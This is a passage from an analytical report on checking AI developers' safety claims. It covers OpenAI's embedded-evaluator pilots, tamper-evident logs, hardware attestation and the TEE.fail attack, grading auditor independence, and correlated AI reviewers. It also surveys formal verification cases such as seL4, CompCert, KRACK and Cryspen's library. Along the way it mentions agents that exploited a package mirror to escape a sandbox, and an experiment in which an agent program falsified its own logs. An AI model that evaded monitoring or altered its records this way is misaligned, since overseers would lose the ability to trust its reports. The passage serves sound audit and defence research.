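Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Two of the groups have also published accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

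| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
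| METR | Undesired behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see what the public doesn't. But the ban on publishing results about internal models keeps a good deal from the public. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise well before release, so the results most relevant to them may be the ones Transluce has to leave out.

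Critics focus on whom the evaluators can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

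The events before the Hugging Face break-in support Von Arx's view, since the people who handled OpenAI's July response didn't know about the message board that another team had seen. An outsider who could search the company's messages might have made the connection, but one who could talk only to approved contacts would have needed one of them to know about both the July response and the message board.

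Employees may also be afraid to speak. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason for some caution, but the terms are public and support their view. Even if the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to say less to an evaluator.

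The contracts do have one advantage over the summer's review, because the assessors may describe how the restrictions affected them. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. A reader can then treat a refusal as evidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that in full audits, auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds information without a good reason.

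The four pilots each address a technical question agreed with OpenAI, and as thezvi notes, none checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. They are closer to research with privileged access than to audits of OpenAI, although their answers could later serve as evidence in an audit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would be breaking a public promise but would not be acting illegally.

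In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, described there as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI chose the four assessors and agreed a separate scope with each. There is no common standard for passing, and each contract determines what the public will learn. Another signatory could choose a single lenient auditor, exclude its test environments and still truthfully say it had been independently assessed.

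Public authorities can get evidence that an invited evaluator can't. OpenAI can decline a request from Transluce for more access, but a judge in a lawsuit can order it to hand over relevant records. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and in November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Legal action is slow and usually starts only after something has gone wrong, and the allegations remain unproven until a court tests them.

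## Records and attestations that outsiders can check

An auditor usually learns about past events from records that the audited party wrote and could have changed. For example, an auditor might ask the company for the proxy's log to check whether any agent contacted a host other than the mirror. If an administrator had deleted the entry for such a contact, the rest of the log would still look normal.

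Records of what AI agents do have the same weakness, because the program that runs the model also writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. The model found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. A model from another vendor repeated the inspection and got the same result.

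Cryptography can make later changes to a log detectable. Related methods tie a program to its source code and show which program a remote machine has loaded.

### Logs with outside witnesses

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a digest of the entry before it. If an administrator edits an entry from March, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the stored digest changes the next entry's own digest too, so the administrator has to recompute every digest up to the present.

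A computer can do that in seconds, so the chain is useful only if somebody outside the company holds an earlier digest. It could work like this:

1. The proxy adds each request to the chain as it happens.
2. Every hour it sends the latest digest to an outside witness, who stores it with the time. The witness doesn't see the entries.
3. At the end of the year the auditor gets the whole log and recomputes the chain.
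4. If a digest differs from the one the witness stored, somebody changed an entry after the witness received that digest.

The administrator can still alter entries from the past hour. The choice of witness also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log run within the same organisation still requires trust in the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly objects that the digests Amazon's cloud service provides for its logs are of little use in a dispute with Amazon.

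Certificate transparency is the model for such logs. Websites prove their identity with certificates from certification authorities, and an authority might mistakenly give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website. Public logs of certificates let the bank look for any it didn't request. *RFC 9162*, the specification of version 2.0 by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that the logs don't prevent such mistakes but let the people affected detect them.

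These logs arrange their digests in a tree so that a checker can verify one entry without downloading the entire log. The log computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each neighbouring pair of digests, and so on until a single digest, the root, covers everything. In a log with seven entries, the operator can show that the fourth is present by supplying three other digests, one for the third entry, one for the first two entries combined, and one for the last three combined. The checker combines them with the fourth entry's digest and compares the result with the root.

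An outsider can also use the tree to check that entries have only been added to the log. Someone who saved the root when the log had four entries needs only one more digest, the combined digest of the last three entries, to confirm that the first four are unchanged. These proofs stay short even for huge logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that 3 kilobytes are enough for a log of 80 million events.

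A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the customer, and each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues concede this and say that people must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a remedy by Syta and colleagues, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. If acceptance requires signatures from more than half of the witnesses, two conflicting versions can both be accepted only if at least one witness signs both.

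The auditor then has to trust that the witnesses don't collude, and that the entries were true when the proxy wrote them. A witness who sees only digests can't tell whether the proxy left out a request, so the auditor also needs to know what program wrote the log.

### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

An expert may find nothing wrong with the source code the company publishes for the proxy, but the machine runs a compiled file, which the company could have produced from different code.

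A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as the compiler storing the time or a folder name in the file. Once developers have removed such differences, outsiders can build the program themselves and compare their file's digest with that of the company's file. If the digests differ, the company's file wasn't built from that source with those tools and settings.

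This could have helped with the malicious LiteLLM releases, which attackers published with stolen keys. If the malware wasn't in the public source code, a rebuild would have produced a different file from the published one. The company's mirror could hold back each new package until two outside groups have rebuilt it and got the same digest. But if the attackers had put the malware in the source, the rebuilt files would have matched, and someone would have had to find it by reading the code.

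The compiler may also be malicious. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes how he built the trap door that Karger and Schell's report had suggested. He changed a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password to the compiled version. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. He compiled this version once and then removed both changes from the source. The resulting compiler turned the clean source into another malicious compiler, which still added the password to the login program.

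Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He adds that the same trick would work in other tools that process programs, and even in a processor's built-in code, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

If everybody uses the same malicious compiler, reproducible builds don't expose the trick, because everybody gets the same malicious file. In a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler described a countermeasure that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The final file should be identical to the suspect compiler if that compiler is clean and its build is reproducible. An attacker would have to plant matching trap doors in both compilers to pass this test. Thompson's moral is therefore too strong for compilers, though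 the tester still relies on the hardware.

### Remote attestation

A customer who has rebuilt the proxy knows what digest it should have, but not whether the company's machine is running that proxy. In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about which software is running, and a distant party can check the statement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the version in AMD's server chips. SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others, from the cloud host's software.

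If the company ran its proxy in such a virtual machine, a customer could check it as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a digest of its initial contents.
2. The customer sends a random number to include in the report, so that the company can't pass off an old report as new.
3. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from values set in the chip during manufacture.
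4. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the digest with the expected one.

The virtual machine can also put its own public key in the report. The attested program signs its log entries with the matching private key, so the customer can tell which entries came from it.

The customer still has to trust AMD, whoever has physical control of the machine, and the proxy program itself. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", so the chip will correctly attest a program even if it has a serious flaw. The digest also covers only what the machine loaded at the start. If OpenAI had attested its package mirror, the reports could have remained correct while agents exploited the mirror's flaws to reach the internet.

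The *TEE.fail* attack made it harder in 2025 to justify trusting whoever controls the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a server's memory and its socket and records the encrypted traffic. They spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can use the repetitions to work out secrets. The researchers extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, and with these keys they could forge reports for software running without any protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD chip, of the kind the proxy would use for its log.

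AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an attacker has to install the device on the machine, so guarded data centres are safer. An attestation report from a server in a company's own office is therefore weak evidence if that company might be the attacker. A report from a large cloud provider's data centre is better evidence, provided the customer can confirm that the machine is there and trusts the provider's guards. Physical attacks are also a problem at the highest assurance level for AI developers, where the auditor assumes that the developer will cheat if it can.

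Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret that attestation relies on in the first generation of these AMD chips. An attacker with this secret can forge reports, including a false claim that the chip runs the latest firmware.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Good evidence doesn't help much if the auditor wants to please the client or has the same blind spots as the system being audited. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes.

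| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider that keeps the logs |
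| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it sends the digest to the witnesses |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI model or other learned component | Someone who defeats the attestation hardware |

An audit's grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 on the first axis, but if that auditor uses the developer's own model to read the agent's account of itself, the audit gets a 0.

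A typical SOC 2 audit of the company would get a 2 for control, because the company pays an outside firm to do it, but only a 1 for evidence if the firm relied on the company's ordinary logs. Outside witnesses would raise the evidence grade to 2, even with the same auditor. The Gujarat arrangement, in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund, would get a 3 for control.

The lowest grade can also mislead, because a 2 on one axis isn't necessarily worth as much as a 2 on another. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with an unrelated model and attested records does better than an audit with a 2 on every axis, even though the team's overall grade is only 1. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

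### When one AI model audits another

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0 the reviewers miss faults independently, and at r = 1 they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a fault is

p² + r p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, r times the variance p(1 − p) of each reviewer's misses. With p = 0.2, both miss 4% of faults if they are independent and 18.4% if r = 0.9, which is barely better than the 20% that one reviewer would miss alone.

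For n reviewers with the same correlation between each pair, the effective number of independent reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of independent reviewers whose average result would vary from fault to fault as much as the average of the n actual reviewers. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

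| Correlation r | Both of two reviewers miss (p = 0.2) | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Effective number of ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 1 |

When one AI model audits another of the same family, their errors may be highly correlated. A planted instruction that misleads the coding agent may also mislead a reviewer built on the same model, and running ten copies of that reviewer adds little evidence. Anthropic had a Claude model review 9.2 million transcripts of Anthropic's own models. The review found no further serious problems, but this would be stronger evidence if an unrelated model with the same miss rate had done the review.

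Models from different vendors aren't fully independent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated generated text, so the figure may not carry over to audits. Systems can also fail together without sharing components. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

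We also can't work out from the effective number how often an entire panel misses a fault. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44 between reviewers' misses, about 4.6% of faults would get past all nine reviewers if there are some faults that every model misses. If faults instead differ gradually in difficulty, the figure could be about 0.9%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second agent of the same family would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, even if the logs contained evidence of them. For an outside firm with an unrelated model and attested records, the figure is at least 77.3% for every type of fault they consider. Both figures come from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. To get 5.9%, they assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first,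 and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

One way to avoid shared blind spots is to use a check that doesn't use an AI model, such as the company's connection test. But the same engineer may have forgotten name lookups both when configuring the proxy and when writing the test.

### Unaltered records of only some events

A record can get the top grade for evidence and still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a cut-off web response, taken from a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 of them because its tool might have read only part of the response. For 74 of the 82, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit.

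Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it leaves out and why. The proxy's log might include a note that it covers all requests that reached the proxy but no name lookups. A customer could then see that the log alone can't support the claim about the mirror.

Such a statement still depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever writes it. Dai and colleagues made one agent program falsify its own record as it ran. The program left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14, but its hash chain was valid in all 28. Another program, SWE-agent, lost real tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs without any manipulation.

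Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues changed each of 115 records in one place. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

A second record, kept outside the agent program, worked much better. It logged the program's traffic with the model and the processes the program started. The researchers then checked this record and the program's own against each other. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. The researchers partly checked this assumption by comparing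 their record with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine a firm that claims a person approves every external email. To support that claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records. The agent's signed log shows three emails, but the mail server shows four. The log's signature is valid, but the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email or a person used the same account. Zhao and colleagues would mark the verdict on that email as undecidable and name the record that would settle it.

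For the company's claim, the second record should come from a network gateway that all traffic from the laptops must pass through, including name lookups and traffic from developers at home. Someone other than the team responsible for the proxy should keep this record. A connection that appears at the gateway but not in the proxy's log may have bypassed the proxy. The mirror's outgoing connections need a separate record, because data that leaves through the mirror would look like ordinary mirror traffic in both other logs.

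## What a mathematical proof of security establishes

A mathematical proof can cover requests that nobody has sent yet, including ones an attacker has not yet thought of, while two independent records can show only what the company's proxy did last year.

In formal verification, a specification states exactly what a system must do or must never do, and a model describes the system mathematically. The model can be as detailed as the program's source code together with a definition of what each instruction does. A program called a proof assistant checks the proof that the model meets the specification. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the proof.

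### A small proof about the proxy

Suppose the proxy has a list of rules, each naming a permitted host, and handles every request like this:

1. If the list is empty, refuse the request.
2. If the first rule matches the request, grant it.
3. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the rest of the list.

The specification is that the proxy never grants a request unless some rule in the list matches it. The proof works by induction on the length of the list. With an empty list the proxy grants nothing, so the claim is true. Now suppose the claim is true for every list of n rules, and take a list of n + 1. If the first rule matches, the proxy grants the request, and the claim holds because a rule matched. If the first rule doesn't match, the proxy gives the answer it would give for the other n rules, and by assumption it grants a request there only if one of them matches. The claim is therefore true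 for lists of every length and for every possible request, which no amount of testing could show.

A proxy that refuses every request would also meet this specification, so the company needs to prove a second theorem: that the proxy grants every request with a matching rule. This proof is just as short.

Both theorems can be true while the dummy key leaves the sandbox:

- The rule may be wrong. Suppose an administrator permits every host whose name ends in "example.com", and anyone can rent a name there. The attacker's request has a matching rule, so the proxy correctly grants it.
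- The model may be wrong. In the model, the proxy connects to the host it has checked. The real proxy checks the host's name and then asks a resolver for the address, so an attacker who controls the resolver's answer can redirect the connection.
- A part beneath the proxy may fail. The compiler may translate the procedure incorrectly, or another program may overwrite the list of rules in memory.

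Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give the row-hammer attack as an example of how hardware can violate this assumption. In this attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. The theorem is still true of the model after such an attack, but the model no longer describes the machine.

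The parts that a proof assumes to be correct are called the trusted computing base. For the proxy, these include the specification, the proof assistant, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

### Proofs by reduction in cryptography

When cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure", they usually mean they have a proof that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that is assumed to be hard, such as factoring a huge number. This kind of proof is called a reduction. If the problem really is hard, breaking the scheme is hard too.

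A reduction often gives a numerical bound. Suppose it turns any attacker who forges a message with probability ε into a method that solves the hard problem with probability at least ε/q, where q is the number of messages the attacker has seen. If nobody can solve the problem with probability above 2^−80, then ε is at most q × 2^−80. An attacker who has seen 2^30 messages, about a billion, has at most a 2^−50 chance of forging a message.

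Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers rely on them because capable people have failed to solve them for decades, which is the same kind of evidence as a failed attack. A reduction also concerns the scheme's design, while formal verification shows that the code follows the design, so verified code can still implement a weak cipher. Researchers usually write reductions by hand for other researchers to read, although Murray and van Oorschot mention tools, such as EasyCrypt and CryptoVerif, that can check them.

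### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo every protection above it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification prescribes. They believe it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

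The method is called refinement. The researchers proved that for every step the C program can take, the specification allows a matching step, and that the program and specification still correspond afterwards. They did this in two stages, from the specification to a detailed design and from the design to the code. The model lets user programs do anything, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with malformed requests.

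The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimate that building and proving another similar kernel would take 8 person-years, about twice as much work as building an ordinary one.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

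A proof also has to be updated when the code changes. When the developers added one feature that affected less than 5% of the code, proving everything again took about a person-year, because the feature broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Updating the proof for a small extra system call took less than a week.

In 2009 the researchers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later proofs shortened this list. For example, a proof about the compiled file removed the need to trust the compiler, according to the blog microkerneldude. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds proofs about access control and information flow. Heiser's *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (2019) still listed three gaps: the kernel's start-up code had no proof, the model of caches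 was abstract, and the proofs didn't rule out timing leaks.

### CompCert and its competitors

The seL4 evidence leaves open whether a careful team without proofs would have done as well. Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs, made a direct comparison possible for compilers. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

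Over three years, researchers using the testing tool Csmith reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Csmith found six cases of wrong output from CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more errors arose because the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, and the next tool in the chain caught those. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end.

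Csmith also found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler, the part that optimises the program, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong output.

The results of testing with Csmith are some of the best evidence for formal verification, because the same test was used on verified and unverified programs and kept finding bugs in the unverified ones. The results don't show that CompCert, a verified C compiler, is perfect, since Csmith uses only part of the C language.

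### A red team against a verified helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against attackers in its HACMS programme, which covered quadcopters, helicopters and cars. In the threat model described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers knew everything about the design and had the source code, but could not touch the vehicle. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct.

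A red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The team could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the quadcopter. Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the roughly 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software had no memory errors, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motors would eventually respond to every valid message it received. The red team had another six weeks with the new software and could not disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

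DARPA's *HACMS* describes a harder trial with Little Bird, an unmanned version of a military helicopter. After the red team failed in the first round, DARPA gave it control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. The team could not get from there into the rest of the system, even when it tried again in flight with two test pilots on board.

These failed attacks are more informative than most because the red team had broken into the original versions, which makes the comparison similar to a negative test. However, the original quadcopter had practically no security, and the researchers changed much more than the proofs required. They added authentication, replaced the main chip and divided up the software, so a good team using conventional methods might also have kept the attackers out.

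The guarantee that the hackers would remain in the camera's part of the system depends on the hardware and on everything else the proof assumed, so DARPA's phrase "mathematically guaranteed" is too strong. Klein, Andronick and colleagues are more careful in *Formally verified software in the real world*, where they say that a verified kernel which isolates subsystems can make a system highly robust "even without formal proof of its overall security".

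### Bugs at the edge of the proof

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems and found 16. The systems were distributed, meaning that several machines work together and must agree on the data even if messages are lost or a machine fails.

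| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification of one system allowed it to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could lead the tool to accept an incorrect program |
| Code that connects the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Proven protocol code | 0 | |

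Most of a proof's assumptions are tested against real conditions in the connecting code. The proof for the server that crashed assumed that each request would arrive whole, but the network does not guarantee this. In the same system, a client could inject extra commands by putting a line break in its request.

The zero in the last row is just as important, because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol mistakes. Protocols are notoriously difficult, and even mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes. A proof of the design alone doesn't give the same benefit. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement Raft, a protocol with a formal specification, and attributes them to the step from specification to code. Antithesis sells a testing product, but its explanation fits the earlier results, since one of the three systems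 had a proof about its Raft code and no bugs there.

Three prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed. But most of the bugs they found were in a few hundred lines per system, and the testing tool they built for those lines detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A team with a limited budget for testing verified software should probably spend it on testing those lines.

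### KRACK, OCB2 and Spectre

In 2017 the researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the handshake that a device and a Wi-Fi access point use to agree on an encryption key. Other researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part, and both properties still hold during the attack.

The handshake has four messages, and the device starts using the key after the third. If the fourth gets lost, the access point sends the third again. The attacker blocks the fourth message on purpose, and the device responds to the repeated third one by installing the same key again and resetting its packet counter. The counter and the key together determine the random-looking stream of bits that the device combines with each packet. After the reset, two packets p₁ and p₂ use the same stream s. Their encrypted versions are c₁ = p₁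 ⊕ s and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ s, where ⊕ means that two bits combine to 1 exactly when they differ. Anyone who records both packets can compute

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

Combining two packets encrypted with the same keystream cancels the keystream out, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet learns the contents of the other without learning the key. The model used in the proof did not include when a device installs the key.

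OCB2 is a rare case in which the proof itself was wrong. It is a cipher mode, a way of using a cipher for short blocks to encrypt and authenticate whole messages. It came with a reduction from 2004 and became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 the cryptographers Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who can have a single chosen message encrypted can forge another. The reduction used two variants of the underlying cipher and was valid only if an attacker could not make them interact in a certain way, which OCB2 allowed. The cipher itself was sound, and the attacker did not need to break it. Experts had relied on a false theorem for fourteen years. A proof assistant would not have accepted the faulty step without a justification.

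Spectre, the 2018 attack that Böhme cites as a counterexample to seL4's confidentiality, is a similar case to KRACK. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. Suppose a program reads item i of an array only if i is within the array's length. The processor may read memory beyond the array before it finishes checking i. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can detect this trace by measuring how long later reads take.

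seL4's information-flow proof, which took 3.5 person-years and was complete in November 2012, did not cover timing, and the researchers had never claimed that it did. So Spectre did not contradict the theorem. It showed that the channel they had left out was more dangerous than most engineers had thought.

Murray and van Oorschot describe another gap in the same proof. The researchers warned that on some future processor the kernel might fail to clear hardware state that it never used itself, and that one program could then use this state to signal to another. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind that they had missed on the processor for which they had done the proof. The researchers then used a more detailed model of the processor to look for others.

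### The dispute over Cryspen's library

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, dated 5 February 2026, criticized Cryspen for advertising "the highest level of assurance" while libcrux and a related library had serious vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software, the security firm of the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, sells reviews of this kind.

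One of the flaws was in a message counter that no proof covered. The counter returned to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages, so two messages could use the same key and counter value. The KRACK attack forces the same reuse on a Wi-Fi device.

A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) set out what the company's proofs cover. For the verified parts of libcrux, they cover functional correctness and the absence of certain runtime errors. Not all of libcrux is verified, and users must also trust the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries. Cryspen does not guarantee that the compiled program is free of timing leaks, and Bhargavan asks users who worry about them to talk to the company first.

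He also describes HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, a tiny part of the library. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux.

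Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) answered with three. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, and one is easy to check by hand. ML-KEM compresses numbers and later expands them again by rounding 3329 × y / 2^d to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N, one adds N/2 and then rounds down, so the right formula is

⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification added 1664 instead, which is the right number for the compression step, which divides by 3329. For d = 10 and y = 1, the specification gives 4, but the correct result is 3. The running code used the right formula, so this error harmed no users.

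The specification is wrong, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input for five values of d. When d = 11, they disagree on only about 31% of inputs. For example, both give 0 when y = 0.

The third bug is more troubling because it concerns whether anyone had checked the proof. One step in the proof stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The proof assistant did not reject this step because Cryspen's build system, by default, made it accept the slower modules without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed this module as verified for correctness. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before it enters the library, but Symbolic Software found no automatic process that switched on the check for these modules. Anyone with a copy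 of the code from that week could settle the disagreement by running the build.

The developers could have found the unchecked modules with a negative test, by adding an obviously false statement, such as 1 = 2, to each module and checking whether the build failed. Equifax's inspection device had the same defect. It raised no alarms because it wasn't inspecting anything.

Whether Bhargavan's claim was false depends on what "verified code" includes. In all three cases the program that users run behaved correctly, and the errors were in the specification or the proof. But a specification error defeats the purpose of the proof. If the developers had completed the missing proofs, they would have either found the mismatch or changed correct code to fit a wrong formula.

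The final version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, June 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. It reports that one of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. It also finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but large differences in how well the two projects documented their limits and ran their proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to Cryspen's tools.

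Kobeissi and Cryspen both have a commercial interest in the dispute, but the main technical findings don't depend on trusting either, because they come with line numbers and examples that others can recompute. Cryspen's handling of the flaws also drew criticism. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the notices that warn users.

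The proofs had also brought some benefit outside Cryspen. According to *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a set of slides on libcrux from the OpenSSL Conference, the verification work uncovered KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several widely used implementations of the method behind ML-KEM. These implementations divided secret numbers, and the time a division takes can reveal information about them.

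### Proofs written by AI

The amount of work seL4's proof took explains why people want AI models to write proofs. The task suits unreliable models because a proof assistant will reject every wrong proof they produce, as long as its checking is actually turned on.

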